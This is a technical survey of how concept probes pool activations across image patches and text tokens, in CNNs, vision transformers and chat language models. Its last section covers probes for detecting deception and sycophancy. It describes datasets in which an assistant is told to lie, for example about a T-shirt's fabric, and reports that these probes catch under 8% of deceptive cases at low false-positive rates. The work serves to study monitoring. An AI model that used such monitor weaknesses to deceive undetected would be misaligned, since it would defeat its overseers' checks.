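*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still compared its method with Network Dissection and Net2Vec.

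### Texture in place of the object

A larger kernel is useful because a probe with a small one may learn the wrong concept. Suppose the training labels mark every cell inside a bird's outline as positive. If the kernel is much smaller than the bird, it covers part of the wing at one cell, part of the back at another and part of the belly at a third. All of these parts have feathers, but none includes enough of the bird for the probe to use its shape. A probe that relies on feathers would flag a feather duster and miss a bird in silhouette.

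How much this matters depends on the layer. At the end of VGG16's second block, a one-cell probe has information from a patch 14 pixels wide, which would show little more than plumage on a bird 60 pixels long. At the last convolution, the effective field could cover the whole bird. A kernel h cells high adds 16(h − 1) pixels to the height of the full field at that layer, so a 3-cell kernel would raise it only from 196 to 228 pixels.

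### Schwalbe's test with body parts

In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) tested whether probes need larger kernels for larger concepts, and whether networks represent a concept differently at different sizes. The motive was road safety, since a pedestrian detector should recognise a leg at any distance.

The study probed three networks: the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16, and Mask R-CNN, a larger network that locates objects. The concepts were legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in photographs from the MS COCO collection, where annotators had marked people's joints and facial features. Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between these marks, then sorted people by height relative to the image:

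- far, from 0.2 to 0.38;
- middle, from 0.38 to 0.71;
- close, from 0.71 to 1.33.

Each category had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples of every body part.

Probes trained on all sizes used a single cell, as in Net2Vec. For AlexNet and VGG16, Schwalbe also trained probes on one size category at a time, some with a single cell and some with a kernel sized to the body part. The kernel's height and width were fixed fractions of the average person's height in the category: 0.3 by 0.1 for legs, 0.2 by 0.15 for arms, 0.1 by 0.1 for feet and hands, and 0.04 by 0.04 for eyes.

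The probes trained on all sizes showed no bias towards any size beyond what Schwalbe expected from the scoring measure. Training on only one size sometimes made results worse even on people of that size, which suggests that the network represents different sizes in partly the same way. The weight vectors supported this, since in the best layers those for single sizes had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector trained on all sizes, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors for distant people differed most. Sized kernels improved some results but rarely changed which layer was best. Schwalbe concluded that the representations were mostly size-invariant and that larger kernels were unnecessary.

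This is good evidence that one set of weights can find a body part over a wide range of sizes, since the tallest people in the test appeared more than six times as tall as the shortest. But Schwalbe discarded people who appeared very small, so the study doesn't show that the most distant pedestrians produce the same activation pattern.

The evidence on kernels is weaker because many of the comparisons in the late layers, where the probes generally did best, were between nearly identical windows. For a person as tall as the image, the leg kernel covers about 4 by 1.4 cells of VGG16's last grid, but the eye kernel covers only about half a cell in each direction. For people a third of that height, even the leg kernel is barely larger than one cell. Each cell in the late layers also had a wide receptive field already.

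IoU also doesn't show whether a probe has learned texture. A probe that responds to bare skin or trouser fabric could mark legs fairly accurately without using their shape. A better test would run the probe on legs with unfamiliar textures and on other objects that have the textures of skin or trousers.

### When the training settings are to blame

Before running these tests, Schwalbe had to solve the problem of Net2Vec's low scores on object parts, where its average IoU was below 0.05. These scores could easily be mistaken for evidence that a one-cell window contains too little information about a hand, or that the network does not represent hands.

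Schwalbe reproduced the low scores and found that a probe could get them by marking the whole image as positive. The shared area is then the part itself and the combined area is the whole image, so a part that covers 2% of the image gives an IoU of 0.02.

New training settings fixed this without enlarging the window. Schwalbe replaced the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, with one called Adam. The batch size fell from 64 images to 8, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, rose from 0.0001 to 0.001. The new loss, the Dice loss, was

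1 − 2Σ(M · P) / (ΣM + ΣP),

where M is 1 inside the labelled part and 0 elsewhere, and P is the probe's output at each pixel. Marking the whole image when the part covers 2% of it gives a loss of 0.96, close to the worst possible value of 1.

Net2Vec's original loss weights each pixel by the share of pixels in the opposite class. If a part covers 2% of the image, pixels inside it get a weight of 0.98 and pixels outside get 0.02, so the two groups have equal total weight. A probe that has learned nothing then minimises its loss by outputting 0.5 everywhere. Because 0.5 is also the threshold for marking a pixel, a slight upward shift would mark the entire image. This may be how the useless masks arose, although Schwalbe found that a similar loss, with weights recalculated for each batch, could also work. The optimiser and learning rate probably contributed.

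The successful probe used the same one-cell window but different training settings, so the low scores were not evidence that the window was too small.

The scoring measure can also create an apparent size effect. Schwalbe notes that IoU penalises errors on small objects more than on large ones. If a probe marks a 2-by-2-cell object one cell too far left, the shared area is 2 cells and the combined area is 6, for an IoU of 0.33. The same mistake on an 8-by-8-cell object gives 56/72, or 0.78. A low score on distant people therefore doesn't show that the network represents them poorly. But researchers could miss a modest real bias if they attribute the whole difference to the measure.

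### A concept at one place

A probe on the flattened map has separate weights for every cell, so it can learn where a concept appeared in the training images as well as what it looked like. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) define two conditions for this.

A layer has a spatially dependent representation of a concept if some function φ can recover the concept's location from the layer's activations. That is, φ(aᵢ) = μᵢ for every image i containing the concept, where aᵢ is the image's full list of activations and μᵢ is the concept's location. Convolutional layers tend to have this property because different cells depend on different regions of the image.

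The other condition concerns the probe. A concept vector v is spatially dependent with respect to two places if

a₁ · v > a₂ · v

for every a₁ from an image with the concept at the first place and every a₂ from an image with it at the second. For any finite set of images, some threshold will then flag every image with stripes on the left and none with stripes on the right. The false-negative rate on the right would be 100%, even if the network represented stripes equally well on both sides.

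To test whether this happens, Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of simple objects with controlled colours, shapes, textures and positions. They trained some probes on examples where the concept could appear anywhere, and others on examples where it appeared only on the left or only on the right. They also restricted where stripes appeared in ordinary photographs, partly by greying out areas of the image.

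They then rearranged each concept vector into the shape of the original grid and computed the length of the weight vector at each cell. A length near zero means that whatever appears at that cell hardly affects the score. When the concept could appear anywhere, the lengths were roughly uniform on average, although individual probes could still have larger weights in some places. When the concept appeared only on one side, the weights were concentrated there and were almost zero elsewhere. A probe trained on red objects at the left would therefore barely respond to a red object at the right.

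A biased probe can also mislead researchers about what the network uses. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which shifting the activations slightly along the concept vector raises the network's score for that class. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise the class "striped triangles on the left". Vectors for stripes anywhere and stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, but the vector for stripes on the right often did no better than vectors trained on random images. The scores differed because the class depended on location, but someone who had accidentally collected only examples with stripes on the right might have concluded that the network ignored stripes.

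### Sharing weights and training on outlines

A probe that gives a filter the same weight at every cell can't learn to prefer a particular place. For a linear probe, this is equivalent to summing or averaging each filter's activations across the cells. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) compared such probes with flattened ones, which learn a separate weight for each filter at each cell, on 148 kinds of object using a late layer of ResNet-50. That layer has 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel photograph, so a flattened probe has 49 times as many weights to learn from the same 100 training images.

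They first showed that a probe can do well without learning the object. They trained a probe to detect horses, collected 50 horse-free images that it flagged as horses, and trained a second probe with those images as its "horse" examples. Across all the concepts, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time on balanced test sets, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The two kinds also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

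Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to features that accompany the object, such as grass around a horse. That is plausible for many concepts, but some of the wrongly flagged images may have shown animals that look like horses. If so, the second probe did learn something about horses.

For a stricter test, they cut out the objects and placed them on random backgrounds. They also calculated what share of the positive evidence for a concept came from cells inside the object's outline. The table gives averages over five repeats, and chance accuracy is 50%.

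| Training labels | Weights across cells | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Separate | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Whole image | Shared | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Object outlines | Separate | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Object outlines | Shared | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of both vectors | Separate | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
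| Average of both vectors | Shared | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Sharing weights improved both kinds of accuracy in every pair. It also raised the share of evidence located on the object, except in probes trained on outlines, where that share fell slightly. Training on outlines helped most when the background was random but lowered ordinary accuracy, presumably because real backgrounds often help predict the object.

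All the results with random backgrounds are poor, perhaps because the probes relied on the usual surroundings, or because the pasted images disrupted the network's representation of the object. A probe that works well can still have a low share of its evidence inside the outline. ResNet-50's full receptive field is 483 pixels wide, according to *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, so a cell outside the outline can carry information about the object. Shares also tend to be low for objects that fill little of the picture.

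Training a probe on outlines can also encourage it to learn texture. For cars, probes trained on whole-image labels tended to respond to wheels and the road below them, while those trained on outlines responded to shiny metal. This resembles the failure that the texture argument predicts, but it occurred in a late layer with a very wide receptive field. The cause may therefore be that the probe had to mark every part of the car, including doors and bonnets, which have little in common except their surface. If so, a larger window alone would not solve the problem.

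Sharing weights did not remove every effect of place. Flattened probes for buildings often drew evidence from the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Probes with shared weights still did this, though much less. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that padding at the edges gives the network information about absolute position. A probe with shared weights could use that information if it appeared in particular filters near the corners.

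A probe that shares weights across positions still makes an assumption about size. If every cell of a bird contributes equally, a bird that covers 60 cells raises a mean-pooled score 20 times as much as one that covers 3. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect that taking each filter's maximum would make probes insensitive to size as well as place, but did not test this. Schwalbe's results offer some support, since a single set of weights worked for near and distant body parts. However, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used only concepts that appeared in at least 150 images and covered at least 1% of the image, so even the comparisons they did make provide little evidence about the smallest objects.

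## Transformers: large concepts that show in few positions

In a convolutional network, the receptive field limits what information a cell can contain. A vision transformer has no such limit, because attention gives every patch access to the whole image from the first layer. The information in each patch depends instead on training, and a concept that covers half the image may show clearly in only a few patches.

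### Class token, average or single patch

A probe on the class token relies on the network having already gathered information about the concept into that one position, whatever the concept's size in the picture. Averaging the patch activations relies on the concept changing many of them, while taking their maximum relies on it changing at least one.

The network's training affects which assumption is right. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared image transformers trained to classify from the class token with others trained to classify from an average of the patches. The two kinds did about equally well when each was probed on the same input its own classifier used. But in the class-token network, probes on individual patches did very poorly. The class token gets all its information about the picture from the patches, so they must have held the evidence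 earlier in the network. By the layer that was probed, that evidence was hard to recover from any single patch.

### How many of a concept's tokens stand out

Goldberg and colleagues measured how much of a concept's area carries a readable sign of it. They used CLIP's image encoder, the text model Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which takes both images and text. Their six main datasets mark where each concept appears:

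- COCO, 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes;
- Pascal, 4,503 photographs with objects and their parts outlined;
- OpenSurfaces, 3,578 photographs labelled by material, such as wood or fabric;
- PERSUADE, 8,868 school essays with counterclaims and rebuttals marked;
- El Capitan, 2,232 reviews of an Apple operating system, labelled by topic;
- GoEmotions, 5,427 Reddit comments labelled by emotion.

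The Reddit comments originally had labels only for the whole comment. To create a marked span, the researchers had GPT-4o write neutral sentences around the emotional text.

They obtained a vector for each concept in five ways. Two used the labels, taking either the average activation of positive examples or a linear probe without an offset. Two grouped activations into clusters without labels, then took either the centre of a cluster or a linear probe for membership in it. The fifth used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

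The comparison tokens for each concept came only from inputs that lacked it, because tokens near a concept can pick up information about it through attention. In early layers, the scores of tokens inside and outside a concept overlapped heavily. In deeper layers, some of the inside scores rose far above the rest. On OpenSurfaces, the share of inside tokens scoring above the 98th percentile of outside tokens peaked at about 40%. At that share, a wooden table covering 50 patches would have about 20 above that threshold and 30 that score much like background. The shares were generally lower for text.

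Even the 98th percentile is too low a threshold for a detector. By definition, 2% of outside tokens exceed it, which is about 4 patches in a 196-patch photograph. If the scores were independent, 98% of photographs without wood would have at least one such patch, so it is not very informative that most photographs with wood have one too. A useful threshold has to be much higher, and fewer of the table's patches will exceed it.

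Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens above the detection threshold SuperActivators. At each concept's best threshold, most inputs containing the concept had at most about one SuperActivator per five tokens the concept covered. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog's patches scored fairly high for "person" as well as "animal", but only "animal" had SuperActivators there.

This is good evidence that the trace extent can be much smaller than the concept extent, at least for a probe that uses one direction. The other patches of the table may still represent wood in a form that this probe does not detect.

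### Detection from the highest score

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether the highest token score in an input could show that a concept was present. They measured accuracy with F1, which is

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. Every pooling rule got its own best layer and threshold for each concept, chosen on separate data. The table gives results for linear probes on Llama. "Prompt" means asking the model directly whether the concept is present.

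| Dataset | Maximum | Mean | Last token | Class token | Random token | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| PERSUADE | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

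Across these datasets, the maximum had the highest average F1 in 47 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of concept vector. But some of the alternatives were weak, such as using only the last token. An image's last token is normally its bottom-right patch, where there is no reason to expect a trace of a bus or a cat. In GoEmotions, the instructions to GPT-4o called for neutral filler after the emotion about three quarters of the time, so the last token usually came from the filler.

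The mean was also at a disadvantage because its probe weights were trained on single tokens rather than averages. The text results show the effect of this mismatch. Llama has no class token for text, so the researchers used the average of the token activations instead. With a linear probe, the "mean" and "class token" columns therefore apply nearly the same operation to text and differ mainly in whether the weights were trained on single tokens or averages. Training on averages raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.07. The maximum still led by 0.09 to 0.12, so its advantage on text does not come only from better-matched weights. The image results include no mean-pooled probe trained on averages, so mismatched weights may explain part of the maximum's lead there.

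In another test, the researchers kept the maximum but set its threshold so that a chosen share of the concept's own tokens would exceed it, and they varied that share. Detection was best for most concepts when only the top 5–10% of those tokens exceeded the threshold. Using 10% for every concept beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets, including two synthetic ones. The exception was PERSUADE, where it scored 0.52 and the best alternative scored 0.55.

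Goldberg and colleagues conclude that reliable evidence lies in this small top group, and that including more of the distribution adds noise. That is true of a maximum, since lowering its threshold lets background tokens trigger it. But averaging the 20 highest scores, or the scores in a small neighbourhood, might extract something from the other 90% of the concept's tokens. The comparison didn't include any rule of this kind.

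Sparse autoencoder features were an exception. The maximum remained competitive, but F1 hardly changed with the share of tokens above the threshold. The researchers suggest this is because the autoencoder's training already sets most weak responses to zero. If so, a strict threshold has little noise left to remove.

### Why a few tokens pull ahead

The proposed explanation starts with a single attention head, the part of a layer that computes one set of attention weights. Goldberg and colleagues assume that this head uses the same concept direction v to set those weights and to pass information between tokens.

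Let sᵢ = v · xᵢ be the concept score of token i. The head gives the pair i and j an attention logit of γsᵢsⱼ, and it adds λsⱼ to token i's score in proportion to the resulting weight. With γ and λ both positive, the new score is

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼsⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ) and the weights for each i add up to 1.

A token with a score of 0 attends equally to all tokens, so it receives λ times their plain average. A token with a high score attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens and receives more. The gap Δ between any two tokens therefore widens:

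Δ′ = (1 + λγV)Δ.

V is the variance of the scores under the attention weights, averaged over attending scores t between the two tokens' scores. It appears because, when the weights are proportional to exp(tsⱼ), the weighted average of the scores rises with t at a rate equal to their weighted variance. That variance is positive unless all the scores are equal.

Some gaps widen faster than others. The slope of the update changes with the attending token's score at a rate of λγ² times the third central moment, which is the weighted average of the cubed distances from the mean. This moment is positive when a few scores lie far above the rest. Gaps between high scores then grow faster than gaps between lower ones, and a small group separates from the rest.

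The lead eventually shrinks relative to the top score. As the top score rises, every token with a positive score ends up giving nearly all of its attention to the top-scoring token. These tokens then all receive about the same amount, λ times the top score, so each token's shortfall as a share of the top score is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ) at each layer.

A small example shows both stages. Suppose 18 background tokens score 0, one token scores 1 and another scores 2, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. Applying the update four times gives:

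| Updates | Background | Middle token | Top token | Middle as share of top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.31 | 2.73 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 2.18 | 4.06 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4.19 | 6.09 | 69% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 7.24 | 9.14 | 79% |

The first update widens the gap between the top and middle tokens by 42% and the gap between the middle token and the background by 24%. The middle token then starts to catch up in relative terms, and by the fourth update even the background has a substantial score. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks run out of layers before the scores even out completely, and that noise delays this further.

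The simple version assumes that nothing else in the network affects the scores. A second version allows limited noise, but then a gap is sure to grow only if it is already large compared with the spread of all the scores. Both versions let every token attend to every other, which fits an image transformer better than a language model, where tokens can't attend to later ones. The theory also assumes that a few tokens start ahead, without explaining how. A background token that started ahead by accident would benefit in the same way.

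The researchers found at least one such head for every concept in each of the real models, with a median of six. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing these heads first reduced the gap between the top 5% of tokens and the middle of the distribution more than removing heads in random order did. This is strong evidence that the heads help produce the gap in the layers tested. It does not show how much of the final gap they account for, since other parts of the network also change the scores.

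### Attention probes change the ranking of image models

Probes can also favour a few patches by using learned attention instead of a maximum. Researchers who compare image models increasingly use this method, which they call attentive probing. It matters most for masked image models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. In the best known of these, the masked autoencoder (MAE), no training objective applies to the class token's output.

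Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, found that MAE's class token instead attends mostly to itself and spreads the rest of its attention almost evenly over the 196 patches, so reading it is much like reading an average of the patches. They replaced it with an attention probe that computes one weight per patch from a single learned vector. In a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object, this adds about as many parameters as one more kind of object would.

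*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) tested a larger probe with many such vectors, called queries, each with its own set of weights over the patches. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs each probe classified correctly, with the network unchanged. The last column comes from this second study, which used different training settings, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

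| Model | Average of patches | Class token | One query | Many queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM (masked) | 54.3 | 51.5 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| MAE (masked) | 65.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 | 75.6 |
| BEiT v2 (masked) | 78.5 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 81.7 |
| CAPI (masked) | 76.2 | None | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| DINO (matches views) | 71.1 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2 (both) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 84.0 |

DINO learns to give similar class-token outputs for different views of the same picture, and a probe with one attention query does no better than a probe on its class token. Attention helps the masked models a great deal, and even changes which model scores higher. With the second study's class-token probe, MAE scores 67.7% and BYOL, which, like DINO, learns from different views, scores 74.3%. With many queries, MAE reaches 75.6% and BYOL 75.1%. Someone who used only the simpler probes might have concluded that MAE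 had learned much less about objects than BYOL.

The same study varied the parts of the larger probe separately on MAE, which helps show whether its success comes just from having more parameters. Averaging the patches gave 66.7% accuracy, and adding a learned matrix that transforms the patches raised this only to 68.0%. Twelve attention queries without the matrix gave 72.1%, and the two together gave 75.1%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the attention queries, which set how much weight each patch gets. The queries that put more of their attention inside the object's bounding box also contributed more to accuracy.

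Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found larger gains on a collection of pictures of 200 bird species. Attention raised MAE's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.9%. CAPI's accuracy rose from 25.9% with an average to 79.7% with attention. Two species may differ only in the beak or a patch of wing, so averaging over the whole picture would be a poor way to tell them apart.

Work from 2026 fits this split between models. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained a probe that learns the order in which to read the patches. On MAE, it reached 70.33% on ImageNet, 5.55 percentage points above the best fixed order. On DINOv2, the class token remained the most useful position. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) compares models under four probes, one on the average, one on the class token and two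 with attention, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single choice of probe.

*Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) says that attention helps most when the useful information is "distributed across patch tokens". This can be true of a concept that shows in few positions, because "distributed" here means that the network has not collected the information in one place. The patches that matter may still be few in any one photograph, and their positions differ from one photograph to the next.

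### Small targets in vision-language models

*Attention, Please!* reports gains from attention in vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Replacing an average with attention raises ImageNet accuracy from 84.1% to 86.1% for the image encoder SigLIP and from 85.2% to 87.0% for its successor, SigLIP2. CLIP gains about one point when attention replaces its class token. The gains are modest, probably because an ImageNet photograph usually has one main object that fills much of the frame.

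The difference becomes much larger when the target is small and the image is crowded. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, placed one 14-pixel target in a white image 384 pixels wide. The target was a red, yellow or purple circle or upright triangle. Between 10 and 50 other shapes surrounded it, some with its colour and others with its shape, so only the combination of colour and shape identified it. The probe had to identify that combination in both the original image and an edited version with a different target. Random guessing would get both right 2.8% of the time.

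With SigLIP frozen, probes on the average and on SigLIP's summary of the image got at most 3.5% of the pairs right. An attention probe got 93.5%, although its training labels gave the answer but not the target's location. A probe given the location got 99.3%. The first two probes were almost perfect when the target appeared alone. The encoder therefore represented the target in the crowded pictures, but the pooling lost it.

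Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute this partly to dilution, since the average barely moves when only a few patches change. A probe could compensate with larger weights if the other shapes stayed the same, but they change too. By their measure, replacing the other shapes moved the two global summaries 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target did. For the attention probe, the ratio was about 0.3.

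SigLIP's own summary fails even though it also uses attention pooling. SigLIP's pooling was trained to match whole pictures with captions, whereas the successful probe was trained to find these particular shapes. Attention pooling helps with a small concept only if training rewarded attending to that concept.

Results on real photographs were much weaker. The probe had to answer two questions about objects of the same kind, such as the colours of the upper and the lower animal. An attention probe guided by the question got both right 17% of the time, against about 4% for the global summaries and 2.3% for a probe that saw only the question. A probe given the object's bounding box reached only 33%. Pooling caused some of the failures, but most pairs were still answered incorrectly when the right patches were selected.

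A probe may also find a concept in a form that the model does not use. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, trained attention probes on the 256 image tokens of three models that answer questions about pictures. They then replaced one concept's vector with another's in the activations, which could make a model describe a red rose as blue. Vectors made by averaging each concept's activations changed the descriptions more reliably than vectors from the probes. The probes may have learned whatever best separated the training pictures, including directions that have little effect on the model's answers.

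### Present somewhere, or true of the whole

The SuperActivator results strongly support using a thresholded maximum to detect whether something appears anywhere in a short input. The labels favour that rule because a photograph counts as containing a bus if annotators outlined one anywhere in it, so one reliable patch is enough. Even COCO's "indoor" and "outdoor" labels refer to groups of objects, such as books and benches, not to the whole scene.

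Other properties depend on how much of the input has some feature, or on how its parts relate. One clear face could give the same maximum "person" score in an empty street as in a crowded one. Counting the high-scoring patches would distinguish the two streets better. A network might compute "crowded" and store it strongly in a few positions, and then the maximum score for "crowded" would work, but results for buses and cats can't show that the network does this. McKenzie and colleagues found that averages did better than the maximum for high-stakes conversations.

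In Goldberg and colleagues' tests, the maximum did not do well on one dataset, iSarcasm, which contains sarcastic tweets surrounded by literal text. It led in only one of eight combinations of model and concept vector, though in four of the others the margins of error overlapped. They suspect that this result comes from the way they generated the data. GPT-4o wrote all of each non-sarcastic text but only the text surrounding each sarcastic tweet, so the two groups may differ in style throughout. This difference would favour averages, whether or not sarcasm itself is spread through a text.

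The inputs were also short. The photographs have a limited number of patches, and the researchers used only essays under 800 words. They chose each threshold on inputs like those in the test, so the results do not show how well the maximum would work on a much longer text, where noise alone would raise it.

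## Language models: which tokens the probe may read

Unlike the patches of a photograph, the tokens in a chat transcript belong to different kinds of text, usually a system prompt with the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the assistant's replies, and the formatting markers between them. Before pooling, the token mask determines which of these the probe can use.

### One transcript, several masks

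Bajwa and Poesio trained probes to detect sycophancy, which in their data means agreeing with a user's false belief. In one example, a self-described geography professor believes that Bishkek is in Germany and asks where the assistant believes it is. The assistant answers Germany in the sycophantic reply and Kyrgyzstan in the candid one. The sycophantic transcript has 84 tokens, 12 of them in the reply.

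| Mask | What the probe reads | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | All 84 tokens | Formatting markers dilute the mean |
| Both speakers' words | The professor's message and the reply | The probe may learn to spot false claims by users |
| Reply only | 12 tokens | Most of the reply is the same in both versions |
| Last token of the reply | The full stop | The trace may lie earlier |
| Answer only | "Germany" | Someone has to locate the answer first |

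Bajwa and Poesio let the probe read only the reply. The two replies, and everything before them, are identical up to the name of the country. Since tokens can't attend to later ones, the activations are also identical up to that point. Only the activations at the country and the full stop can differ. These are probably 2 of the reply's 12 tokens, so averaging over the reply cuts the difference to about a sixth. The other ten tokens also add noise, because they vary between examples as the cities and claims change.

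In their deception data, the only difference is in the system prompt, so every token of the reply can carry a trace.

### How a mask can leak the label

The system prompts in the deception data tell the assistant that it is either honest or deceptive. A probe that reads them could get a perfect score by detecting the word "deceptive", but it would be useless for catching a model that nobody had told to deceive. Bajwa and Poesio mask the system prompt for this reason. They also mask the user's message when probing for sycophancy, because in their data a reply can be sycophantic only if the user's claim is false.

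Even when the prompt is masked from the probe, it affects the activations in the reply. The probe needs some of that information, but it may learn to detect the instruction to deceive rather than the model's intention to deceive, because the two always occur together in the training data.

Results on two other datasets suggest this may have happened. In AI Liar, the assistant's answer is the same in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the system prompt differs. For example, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester, and the prompt determines whether that is true. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on this dataset. In Roleplaying, the prompt is the same and the answers differ. For example, a student with a late assignment either admits to poor planning or invents a grandmother's operation. The best probe had an AUROC of only 0.706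 on this dataset.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the probes did better on AI Liar because it resembles the training data. Model size may matter too. They cite a probe by the safety group Apollo Research that scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model, nearly nine times as large as theirs. Since that probe used the same kind of training pairs, the pairs alone can't explain the low score.

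### How formatting dilutes the signal

For high-stakes conversations, Bajwa and Poesio masked the formatting tokens because they made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. If these tokens are as noisy as the rest and carry no trace of the concept, including them reduces the mean's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √0.47, or 0.69.

Formatting that always produces the same scores adds no noise, but it makes the mean depend on message length. Two of the training examples have 31 masked tokens each, with messages of 19 and 24 tokens. Suppose those 31 tokens always score 0 and every message token scores 1. A 10-token message then has a mean of 10/41, or 0.24, while a 100-token message has a mean of 100/131, or 0.76. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the longer message.

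A marker that follows a message can attend to it, so the marker's activation may contain a trace of the message even though the marker itself never changes. The identical answers in AI Liar carry a trace of the preceding text in the same way. Masking such markers could discard useful information, so it would be worth scoring them separately before leaving them out.

### Five probes for three behaviours

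Bajwa and Poesio ran all their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five probes. Four of them fitted weights either by logistic regression or by taking the difference between the two classes' average activations, with either the last token or the mean over tokens as input. The fifth combined logistic regression with learned attention. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.885. The table gives the results on unfamiliar data.

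| Weights | Pooling | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of averages | Mean | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression | Last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression | Mean | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression | Attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

The three probes that use every token were best at detecting high stakes. They were trained on single messages and tested on real conversations with several turns. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the result to the evidence being spread across the text, because the stakes depend on the whole situation.

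For sycophancy, the probe that read only the last token did best, which the paper attributes to the shared wording of the replies. The last token comes just after the country or number that differs between replies, while averaging over tokens dilutes the difference. The attention probe could learn which tokens to weight, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer.

The sycophancy probes may score well partly by detecting agreement with the user. In 29% of the candid training examples the assistant agrees with the user because the user is right, and Bajwa and Poesio say they did not check whether the probes can distinguish this from sycophancy. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above 71% of the candid ones and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. On familiar topics all five probes scored above 0.92, so they had learned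 more than agreement. On the unfamiliar topic, arithmetic, the scores ranged from 0.802 to 0.879. If honest agreement is about as common there, some of the probes may have detected little besides agreement.

The deception results are less clear. With logistic regression, the mean beat the last token by 0.15. With the difference of averages, the last token was slightly ahead, but the margins of error overlap. The low score of 0.571 may have to do with where the training texts end. They stop five words before the end of a sentence, while the test replies are complete, so weights fitted to a last token in mid-sentence may not suit one at the end of a reply.

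These rankings come from one fairly small model and may not hold for other data. Each behaviour had its own style of training text, so differences between behaviours could come from the way their examples were written. Flattery that runs through a long reply would probably leave a different trace from a wrong country in the last word. Bajwa and Poesio also chose one layer per behaviour using a mean-pooled probe based on the difference of averages. They acknowledge that this mildly favours that way of fitting weights, and it may also have favoured the mean over the last token.

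None of the probes would work well as a monitor on its own. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best caught less than 8% of the deceptive or high-stakes examples in the unfamiliar data.

### High stakes on a larger model

The mean, the softmax-weighted average and learned attention also use every token. Learned attention did best in McKenzie and colleagues' tests on a 70-billion-parameter model, but the three differed little across six text datasets, which included medical notes, mental health posts and attempts to elicit harmful answers. The mean was strongest when there was little training data, and the other two needed more examples to reach their best results.

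Using only the last token did poorly throughout. Taking the maximum score across tokens, or across 40-token averages, nearly matched the best methods on one collection of medical dialogues, but not elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that particular words made those dialogues high-stakes. That collection had only 86 test examples, so the exception is weak evidence.

Their explanation that only the averages take every token into account is incomplete for the last token. A last-token probe reads one activation, but that activation can include information from the whole conversation through attention. The network would have to gather the relevant information there, but it is trained to predict the next token, which may not require assessing the stakes.

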